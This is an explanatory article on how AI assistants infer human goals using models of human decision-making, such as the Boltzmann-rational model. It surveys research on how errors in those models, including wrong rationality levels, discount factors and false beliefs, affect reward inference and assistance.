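# How robust is AI assistance to a wrong model of human decision-making?

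## How an assistant relies on a model of the person it helps

An AI assistant is a system designed to help a person reach their goals, such as a robot arm that fetches things for its operator, a program that recommends stock levels to a shop, or a language model that edits a document. People seldom state their goals completely, so the assistant has to infer them from what people do. It also has to predict what a person will do with its help, because a suggestion is useful only if someone follows it. Both tasks require a human model, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their goals, beliefs and situation.

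Every such model is wrong to some degree. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite decades of research on systematic biases in human choice and conclude that nobody will realistically have a perfect model of human behaviour. A model is misspecified when people's actual behaviour differs from it. An assistant is robust if it still helps people when its model is misspecified, and fragile if a small error in the model can lead it to harm them.

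### Decisions, rewards and assistance games

The usual mathematical description of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function that assigns a number to what happens. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

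A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) call it the agent's "rulebook" in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In one of their examples, the assistant sorts the messages in a user's inbox and suggests replies. The value of its actions depends on whether the user cares more about urgent work or social messages, which the assistant cannot observe directly.

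The assistance game adds this hidden reward to the MDP. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot assistant who act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), where aH and aR are their actions and θ encodes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and watches what the person does. If someone stumbles towards the kitchen every morning, that is good evidence that they want coffee, and the assistant should learn to fetch it for them without learning to want coffee itself.

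Because the person and the assistant share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, although nobody programs in either behaviour. Recent versions keep the shared reward. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has the players take turns, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round.

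The solution to an assistance game is a pair of policies, one for each player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly in advance, and that a real assistant has to act without such coordination. Designers can't choose a person's policy, so they commonly fix a model of the human and compute the assistant's best response to it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero* for an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Their assistant plans ahead with a neural network that predicts the human's actions. They warn that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real people.

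### The Boltzmann-rational model

The most popular human model in this research assumes that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the rule in proportional form. Written out in full it is:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over every available action a′. Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward a person with goals θ can expect from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their chance of choosing the best action approaches 100%. If two options have Q-values of 2 and 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, about 73% at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. Choices depend only on the product of β and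 Q, so they can't show whether a person cares twice as much about the outcomes or has twice the β.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, uses the same formula. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to score outputs from their choices. The formula gives the probability that a person prefers output 1 to output 2 as logistic(β · (r1 − r2)), where r1 and r2 are the outputs' rewards and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically use a single fixed β for every annotator and every comparison.

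The Boltzmann model has a principled justification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it as the distribution that assumes nothing about a person's choices except how far they fall short of the best option on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews another justification, which treats people as spending energy to find out which option is best. That paper nevertheless argues for richer models. It also points out that random-utility models, in which a person maximises a randomly perturbed utility, are an equally intuitive account of noisy choice and are widely used in marketing research.

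The more serious weakness is that the formula treats every mistake as random. For any non-negative β, it predicts that people choosing between two options will take the better one at least half the time, but real people can do worse. Horter and colleagues cite the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then judge "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller". This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If the right answer carries the higher reward, no non-negative β can reproduce a majority for the wrong one.

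### Where the human model enters

The assistant uses its human model to read actions as evidence of what the person wants. Inferring a reward function from behaviour in this way goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning, and in its Bayesian form the update is:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

P(θ) is the probability the assistant gave to goals θ before it saw the person act. The human model supplies P(a | θ), the chance that a person with goals θ would have acted this way. In the inbox example, suppose the assistant gives equal odds to "work first" and "friends first", and the user opens a work message before a social one. Suppose also that this order is worth one point more than the reverse to a work-first user, and one point less to a friends-first user. From the same click, an assistant that assumes β = 2 becomes 88% confident in "work first", while one that assumes β = 0.5 reaches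 only 62%.

The assistant also needs the human model to predict how the person will respond to help. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, write this out for an assistant that only gives advice. The person remains free to act as they like, so the assistant's advice changes the world only through the person's reaction:

T′(s′ | s, advice) = Σ π(a | s, advice) · T(s′ | s, a)

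T is the ordinary transition function of the world, and π is the human model, which gives the probability of each action a after the advice. The assistant plans with T′, so it treats the person as part of the process that turns advice into outcomes. If π is wrong, the assistant's model of what its own actions do is also wrong.

De Peuter and Kaski suggest a two-stage π. The person first uses a Boltzmann rule to pick the best action they can think of. They then switch to the advised action with probability logistic(β2 · (Q(advised) − Q(own))), where β2 is a separate reliability parameter and both values of Q are the person's own estimates. Someone who misunderstands the problem can therefore reject good advice while acting sensibly given their beliefs. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) similarly separates the human's MDP from the machine's. Both have the same states and time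 horizon, but the machine's also accounts for how often the human takes its advice.

Gori and colleagues also point out that if users change their habits as they get used to an assistant, T′ changes too. An assistant that learns from experience then has to learn "an ever-moving target".

The two uses overlap. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant treats each reaction to its advice as evidence about the person's goals and biases, so a faulty model can make both its inferences about the person and its plans wrong. An assistant that does the task itself depends much less on predicting reactions, though it still has to know what the person wants done.

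### Ways the model can be wrong

Chan and colleagues organise many human biases around the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a perfectly rational decision-maker:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

Under this model, the person picks the action with the highest average sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. A real person may sometimes fail to pick the best action, misjudge the probabilities P, feel losses more than gains (a change to r), or neglect the future (a lower γ).

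Chan and colleagues studied these departures in simulated people. Experimenters cannot assign a bias to a volunteer, and they cannot check an inference directly against the volunteer's true reward function. Using simulated people limits the evidence, however, because they have only the biases that the researcher thought to include.

The parameter β measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. A shopper with five minutes until closing time chooses less carefully than the same shopper on a quiet morning, so a β that fits one occasion is wrong for the other. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) examines what value to assume and whether a default is good enough.

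*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a short-sighted person who takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus the delay in days, produces this reversal. To this person, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 tomorrow is worth 55. With 30 days added to both delays, the values are about 3.23 and 3.44. When day 30 arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the 100.

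**False beliefs about the world.** A person walks across town to a noodle shop, not knowing it has closed. Evans and colleagues use this case to show that a seemingly pointless walk can reveal a strong liking for noodles. People can also be wrong about what their actions will do, as when a driver misjudges an icy road and skids. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such a person as nearly optimal in the world as they imagine it.

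**Options the person cannot see.** *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The opposite mistake, leaving out an option the person does have, is easier to catch because if the person picks that option, the robot can at least detect that its model is wrong.

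Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, imagine a person showing a robot whether it may walk on the grass, when pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed, a person who only wants to get somewhere is equally likely to take either route, but a person who is teaching will always walk on the grass. The robot starts with a probability of one-half that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. It should lower that probability to one-third if it assumes the person only wants to get somewhere, and to zero if it assumes the person is teaching.

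**Not following advice.** People often don't follow the advice they are given. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. It also cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. The paper models a person's behavior as a weighted mix of the recommended policy and their usual one, with the weight on the recommended policy called the "adherence level". Overriding a recommendation can be the right choice. Warehouse workers at Alibaba fitted some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold.

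### A running example, and how to measure the error

Suppose an assistant is helping someone with a piece of work, and it has two options. It can suggest a change, which is worth 10 if the person follows it correctly and −5 if they misread it. Or it can make a small, safe fix itself, worth 4 whatever the person does. Its nominal model, meaning the single human model it considers its best estimate, gives a probability of 0.8 that people follow the suggestion correctly. The suggestion therefore looks worth

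0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

and the assistant makes it, since 7 beats 4. The example leaves inference aside by supposing that the assistant knows all the payoffs. The only thing it can be wrong about is the 0.8.

L1 distance measures how far the assistant's model of people's responses is from what people really do. It adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible responses. If people really follow the suggestion correctly 70% of the time, rather than the 80% in the nominal model, the L1 distance is |0.7 − 0.8| + |0.3 − 0.2| = 0.2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and at most 2.

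KL divergence measures surprise. It is the average extra surprise, in a logarithmic unit, of someone who expects the model's probabilities and watches the real behaviour:

KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

where p is the true probability of each response and q the assumed one. For the same pair of distributions it comes to about 0.028. Swapping p and q gives about 0.026, so KL divergence, unlike L1 distance, depends on the direction. Hong and colleagues take the average over the true behaviour, as here, because that is where an assistant's data come from. In this direction the divergence is infinite if the person ever does something to which the model gave probability zero. They use it to prove theorems about errors in inference. Either distance can also mark out an ambiguity set, the set of human models that a cautious assistant treats as possible when it plans.

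Regret measures how much the person loses from an error, which distance alone does not show. It is the value lost compared with the best the assistant could have done had it known the true human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead compare against the best joint policy for person and assistant, so their measure also counts losses that arise because the person signalled badly. Freedman and colleagues compare a robot that has the wrong human model with one that has the right model but is still unsure what the person wants, and they score both on the person's true reward. By that measure, regret can be negative when the wrong model happens to lead to an inference closer to the truth.

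The tolerated error is the largest distance between the human model and the person's actual decision-making at which the assistant still chooses the best action. Errors up to that size cause no regret.

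## How an error in the model distorts what the assistant thinks the person wants

Suppose an assistant is trying to learn whether a person prefers report layout A or B. It starts out considering it equally likely that A is worth 0.5 more to them than B and that B is worth 0.5 more than A. The person chooses ten times and picks A six times. Under the Boltzmann model, each choice of A multiplies the odds that they prefer A by e^(0.5β), and each choice of B divides the odds by the same factor. The four choices of B cancel four of the choices of A, and the remaining two bring the odds to e^β to 1.

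If the person's true β is 1, those odds are 2.7 to 1, and the assistant should be 73% confident that they prefer A. An assistant that assumes β = 5 gets odds of 148 to 1 from the same ten choices and becomes 99% confident. Asking the person which they prefer might be worthwhile at 73% confidence, but it hardly seems so at 99%.

The assistant had evidence that its model might be wrong. With β = 5, a person who prefers A picks it 92% of the time and has only about a 0.4% chance of picking it exactly six times in ten. With β = 1, that chance is 25%. But Bayesian updating only compares the hypotheses the assistant is considering, and six choices of A in ten are even less likely if the person prefers B. The assistant can therefore be nearly certain of a hypothesis that fits the data badly.

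*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small simulated mazes called gridworlds. With few demonstrations, its algorithm did best when it assumed the demonstrator was less reliable than they were. Slightly underestimating β was also safer overall than overestimating it.

A wrong β is a simple kind of error, and ten choices are very little data. The more general question is whether a small error in the human model always leads to a small error in the inferred reward. Two mathematical analyses of this question reached nearly opposite conclusions.

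### The case that small errors stay small

Hong and colleagues study an assistant that picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed behaviour most probable under its model of the human. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, and the inferred reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

A small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose actions are continuous, like the angle of a joystick. Then for any human model, any finite set of recorded actions and any margin of error, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that margin of the model in every state, but whose reward the assistant gets badly wrong. The mistake can be comparable in size to the whole range of rewards under consideration. It doesn't depend on an unlucky sample, since every recorded action is the one with the highest probability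 density for this person.

Hong and colleagues build such a person by altering the model only in a tiny window around each recorded action. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and so is θ. A person with θ near 0 likes low numbers, and a person with θ near 1 likes high ones. The assistant sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is about 1. In fact θ is near 0, but for people with this θ, the probability density of actions in a window around 1 is a billion times what the model predicts. If the window is a trillionth wide, the person chooses an action in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the KL divergence from the model stays small.

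It's hard to see how a real person would acquire a quirk located exactly where the assistant happened to record an action. Hong and colleagues make the same point, and go on to prove a much more encouraging theorem:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

The average on the right is over the states the person actually visits, given their true reward. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of an action, as a function of θ, to curve downward everywhere with curvature at least c.

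With plenty of data, the bound follows from comparing how well the true θ and the inferred θ fit the person's behaviour, measured by average log-likelihood. Under the wrong model, the true θ falls short of a perfect fit by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred θ can't fit better than perfectly, so it fits better than the true θ by at most the KL divergence. The average log-likelihood peaks at the inferred θ with curvature at least c, so a true θ at distance d from the peak must fit worse by at least (c/2)·d². Therefore d² is at most (2/c) times the KL divergence.

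How reassuring this is depends on c. For a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and a choice between two options whose values differ by θ, c is about 0.20 if θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which makes the multiplier 2/c about 10. If θ can lie between −3 and 3, c falls to 0.045 and the multiplier rises to 44, because someone who almost always picks the same option reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. In the running example, the KL divergence between the model's 80% and the true 70% was 0.028, so the bound limits the typical error in θ only loosely, to about 0.5 in the narrow range and 1.1 in the wide one.

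The condition can fail in ordinary problems, even though it sounds natural. Hong and colleagues explain it with ice cream: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. It fails in a 3-by-3 grid they describe, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing a person go up is then evidence for two separate ranges of θ, so the single hill becomes two.

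They also work out what the bound means for two familiar biases. If people have false beliefs about what their actions do, the KL divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² · Δ

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest possible reward, and Δ the largest L1 distance between the believed and actual transition probabilities. For short-sighted people with discount factor γ* when the model assumes γ, the limit is

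2 · |A| · R_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)) · |γ − γ*|

Both limits shrink to zero in proportion to the bias, but they are enormous even when the bias is small. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.98, the multiplier on Δ is 25,000, so a Δ of just 0.001 gives a limit of 25, compared with the 0.028 in the example above. The formulas therefore prove that the damage disappears as the bias does, but are almost no help in estimating the damage from a bias of realistic size.

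Hong and colleagues set up three gridworlds with a distant goal worth 3, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth nothing. Moves go astray 30% of the time. The assistant has to infer what the goal is worth, and assumes that the person is close to optimal. The simulated person either underestimates how often moves go astray, and so heads for the goal past the lava, or discounts the future too heavily and settles for the waypoint. In every maze, small KL divergences went with small errors in the inferred reward. In one maze, a false belief of a given size caused larger errors than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more, so the KL divergence predicted the errors better than the size of the false belief did.

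The results looked the same in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the assistant infers the pad's location from how the player flies. The simulated players either misjudged their sideways thrust or had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from ten real people and trained a single policy to imitate them all. These players tended to account poorly for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the assistant assumed near-optimal flying, it estimated the pad's position poorly. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers blended more of the human policy into the assistant's model.

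This is the best evidence in the paper, because nobody chose the bias in advance. But the blend moves the model in a straight line towards the truth, and a researcher improving a model by guesswork has no such line to follow. The test also covers only one averaged policy and a reward with a single unknown number, which matters a great deal.

### The case that small errors can be disastrous

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors an assistant can make and still infer a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They assume the assistant knows the person's entire policy exactly, as it would after unlimited observation.

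Under that test, the Boltzmann model is robust to a wrong β but to no other error. If the inferred reward only has to lead to the same optimal behaviour, the model works for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often, however much their behaviour otherwise differs from the model. A model that assumes people are perfectly optimal is not robust to any error.

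By either standard, an assistant that assumes the wrong discount factor γ or the wrong transition function loses its guarantee. In 2023 Skalse and Abate required exact agreement, and they wrote that a nearly correct γ would "presumably" give a reward function similar to the true one. The following year they found that this was wrong, at least in the worst case.

To test this, Skalse and Abate (2024) needed a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* rejects the plain distance that Hong and colleagues use. Multiplying a reward function R by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the preferences the same. The functions 0.001 · R and −0.001 · R are almost identical as numbers, yet they describe people who want exactly opposite things.

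They use a measure called STARC instead. It removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect how it ranks policies, rescales the remainder to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. Two reward functions that rank policies identically are at distance 0, exact opposites are at distance 1, and unrelated ones are at about 0.5. A small STARC distance guarantees low regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large one guarantees that some choice of policy leads to high regret.

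Their definition of robustness follows from this. Let f be the assistant's human model and g the way the person really behaves, so that each turns a reward function into a policy. Then f is ε-robust to g if

f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies distance(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

The definition requires R₁ and R₂ to be close whenever the assistant could explain the behaviour of a person who wants R₂ by supposing that they want R₁. It also requires that f be this accurate when it is the right model, that the person never behave in a way f rules out, and that f and g differ.

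Skalse and Abate then show that a model is robust to every small change in behaviour exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. If two very different reward functions lead to almost the same behaviour, a slight error in the model can make the assistant mistake one for the other.

No continuous human model, including the Boltzmann model, meets this condition. With β = 1, someone who values A by 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the assistant's conclusion about which option the person prefers. Excluding people with tiny rewards doesn't help, because adding 100 points to both options makes the rewards large without changing how often either person picks A.

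The STARC distance counts this mistake as total because it measures loss relative to what is at stake for the person. In absolute terms, a person who values A only 0.01 more than B loses almost nothing if the assistant gets it wrong. But near-random behaviour doesn't always mean indifference. Someone who cares a great deal and has a very low β behaves the same way, and loses much more from the same mistake.

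Skalse and Abate prove that if the assistant's discount factor is wrong by any amount, a STARC distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed in any environment where actions have consequences. This holds whether the result is judged using the assistant's discount factor or the person's.

In the paper's example, a person can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the person's reward function changes so that reaching the stop adds 90 points and leaving it subtracts 100. Someone with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves exactly as before, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so an assistant that watches them cannot tell the two reward functions apart. But if the assistant assumes a discount factor of 0.95, the change lowers the detour's value by 5, because 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5. If both amounts are 100 times larger, the detour's value falls by 500. Whatever the assistant infers, it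 will be far from at least one of the two reward functions. When the error in the discount factor is smaller, larger amounts produce the same effect.

Errors about the results of actions have the same effect. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery floor on which someone who tries to step right is equally likely to go right, up-right or down-right. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of those moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery floor, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the matching moves to the left get the same values with opposite signs, then on a dry floor the first function rewards stepping right and the second rewards stepping left. An assistant that wrongly believes the floor is dry cannot tell from the person's behaviour which reward function they have.

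### Why a wrong β can be harmless

An error in β turned 73% into 99% in the opening example, but it does no harm here because Skalse and Abate give the assistant unlimited data and let it infer how large the preference is.

Suppose the assistant knows that the person picks A over B 60% of the time. Under the Boltzmann model, β times the difference in value must be 0.41. An assistant that assumes β = 1 concludes that A is worth 0.41 more than B, and one that assumes β = 5 concludes that it is worth 0.08 more. The wrong β scales every inferred difference in value by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the reward function ranks the options.

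In the opening example, the size of the preference was fixed at 0.5 in advance, but ten choices left its direction in doubt, and β determined how much each choice counted as evidence. More data would have settled the direction. After 60 choices of A in 100, an assistant that assumes β = 1 is 99.995% confident that the person prefers A. Many real assistants have only limited data, and Skalse and Abate's plain-language account of their work, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), identifies finite data as a gap that their analysis leaves open.

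Even with unlimited data, the size of the reward matters whenever the assistant weighs it against something on a different scale, such as money or another person's wishes. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge inferred rewards by a score that includes a bonus for randomness, so in their setting a reward function of the wrong size does some harm. They show that this harm grows at most with the square of the relative error, so the upper bound is 25 times higher when the person's β is half what the assistant assumed than when it is 10% lower.

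The theorem also holds only if β is the same for every choice. Suppose a person values A over B by 1 point but makes that choice in a hurry, with β = 0.5, and values C over D by 0.5 points but makes that choice calmly, with β = 2. An assistant that assumes β = 1 for both choices will infer differences of 0.5 and 1, and so wrongly conclude that the preference for C over D is stronger. If it could satisfy only one of the two preferences, it would sacrifice the one the person cares about more. Horter and colleagues address a version of this problem in language-model training by varying β between comparisons, so that the reward model gives less weight to judgements that are likely to be biased.

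### Why the two verdicts differ

Hong and colleagues tested a model of people that had the wrong discount factor and found that the inferred reward got worse only gradually. Skalse and Abate prove that the same error can be disastrous. Both results are correct, and they differ mainly because the assistant starts with different knowledge of the reward in each.

In the gridworlds, the assistant knows the whole reward function except for one number, the value of the goal, so it cannot infer a reward of 90 offset by a penalty of 100. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including ones with huge rewards and penalties that cancel out. A model also fails their test if there is a single bad case, whereas the bound in Hong and colleagues' paper applies to the average over data from one person with one true reward.

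Besides the choice of distance, Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems, and for leaving open how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and warn that someone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

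Restricting the possible rewards can restore the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, and an error in it may do no harm. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a less drastic restriction from van der Laan and colleagues, which requires a known policy, perhaps doing nothing, whose expected reward is zero in every state. If the human model is right, this is enough to identify the reward function exactly. It also rules out the detour trick, because leaving is the only action available at the stop and so must have a reward of zero, not a penalty of 100.

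However, the true reward has to satisfy the restriction. If people care about something the designer has ruled out, the restriction replaces one misspecification with another.

Villin and colleagues offer the most useful recent extension. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different weights. This covers a person who is a little mistaken about the task. The assistant then learns the slightly wrong weights, and its eventual loss is at most a constant multiple of the loss caused by the person's own mistakes. This fits a general result of Skalse and Abate, who show that a Boltzmann model is robust to exactly those people who behave as it predicts for some nearby reward function. So whether a bias looks like a small change in what the person wants may matter more than how large the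 bias is.

More data does not correct the remaining error. Villin and colleagues write that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) found the same in a simulation with 20 states, where the learner could not observe the state directly and estimated it slightly wrongly. Extra comparisons reduced the random error in the inferred reward, but the effect of the wrong estimates remained.

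The optimistic picture is probably closer to the truth for an assistant with a narrow job, whose designers can list nearly everything the user might care about. An assistant that tries to infer someone's goals in general, from whatever they do, is much less protected from errors in its model of how that person makes decisions.

### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Without further assumptions, the assistant can't correct its human model by learning both that model and the reward from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

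A person can be modelled as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Even an assistant that knows the person's behaviour perfectly sees only the two combined, and any reward function can produce that behaviour with some planner. For example, someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and choose moves that achieve it.

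The layout example has the same problem. A person who picks A 60% of the time may value A by 0.5 more than B and have a β of about 0.8. Or they may value B by 0.5 more than A and have a β of about −0.8, which means that they tend to choose what they like less. Both descriptions predict the same choices. Everyone who uses the Boltzmann model rules out the second by requiring β to be positive. This assumption about people is very reasonable, but no observation of their choices could establish it.

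One might hope that the true explanation is at least the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest of all:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what they do at every moment.
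- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and wants to avoid doing exactly what they do.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so an assistant can't use simplicity to tell a person's real goals from their exact opposite. An assistant that maximises any one of the reward functions compatible with the person's behaviour risks at least half of the worst possible regret.

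Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by noting that describing human biases takes a lot of detail and that people often disagree about what is rational. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, though it does assume a reasonable programming language.

People read each other's goals all the time, so inferring goals must be possible despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a goal and what as a mistake, and that an assistant needs some too.

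How much the assistant can learn about what a person wants depends on how much it assumes about the way they make decisions. With the Boltzmann model and unlimited data, it can recover the person's ranking of all policies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a weaker assumption, that the person is still learning and their average regret shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, the assistant can in general learn the person's favourite action in each state but not how they rank the others, so it would not know what to offer when the favourite is unavailable.

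Another option is to bring in information from outside the behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses earlier work by Shah and colleagues that learned people's biases and rewards in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system on examples of behaviour paired with the reward functions behind them, so that it learns the link between the two instead of assuming it. This can handle systematic biases if new users have the same biases as the people in the examples, but it requires someone to say what the people in the examples really wanted.

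## Which wrong assumptions about people do the least harm

Behaviour alone can't show which model of people is right, so a designer must make assumptions about them that will be partly wrong. But the designer can often choose whether the assistant overestimates or underestimates people's skill, foresight and helpfulness, and two errors of the same size can do very different amounts of harm.

If the reliability parameter β is set too high, a single slip can nearly rule out a person's true reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* shows that when someone picks an option worth one point less to them than the best one, the model gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under their true reward function. This limit is 37% for β = 1 and 0.7% for β = 5. If the person never slips, setting β too low mostly just slows the assistant's learning.

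In the paper's simulated gridworlds, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. In the paper's study of seven people steering through a grid with slippery controls, the assistant inferred their goals better with a β fitted to their behaviour on other tasks than with the default of 1. For designers who can't fit β, the advice is to err on the low side.

### Is the person teaching, or just acting?

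People who know that an assistant is learning from them may try to teach it. Milli and Dragan ask what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether a person is doing this. In their terms, a literal person simply pursues their goal, and a literal assistant gives the best response to such a person. A pedagogic person chooses actions that will inform a literal assistant. A pedagogic assistant (others call it "pragmatic") gives the best response to a pedagogic person, so it infers more from each action.

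Let U(person, assistant) be the payoff that the two share. For any task, Milli and Dragan prove that

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic assistant is the best response to a pedagogic person, so a literal assistant can't do better with that person.
2. A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal person does.
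3. The literal assistant is the best response to a literal person, so a pedagogic assistant can't do better with that person.

An assistant therefore never does worse by taking a teacher literally than by reading lessons into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. The proof assumes that teaching doesn't backfire and that the assistant's model of each kind of person is exactly right. It doesn't require people to be rational, but real people don't match such models exactly.

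Milli and Dragan therefore used data that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person walked through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group also earned money for the points of a learner who would watch them and then walk through a different grid. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

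As expected from the proof, the pedagogic assistant did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with teachers. Surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with teachers. This difference wasn't statistically significant, so the cautious reading is that the pedagogic assistant did no better than the literal one even with teachers, the people it was designed for.

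With simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic assistant did better than the literal one. The problem was therefore the model of teachers, even though it was a leading model from cognitive science and tuned to these data. One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

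That can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pedagogic assistant would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. They think the best reason to prefer the literal assistant is that it tolerates these unknown departures.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* found a similar weakness in the related assumption that people choose deliberately between kinds of feedback. Under this assumption, if someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path, the robot might conclude that every available correction was bad. This inference helps if the choice was deliberate. In simulations where people chose at random, a robot that assumed they were being deliberate had high regret. When people were at least moderately deliberate, it mattered little how deliberate the robot assumed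 they were.

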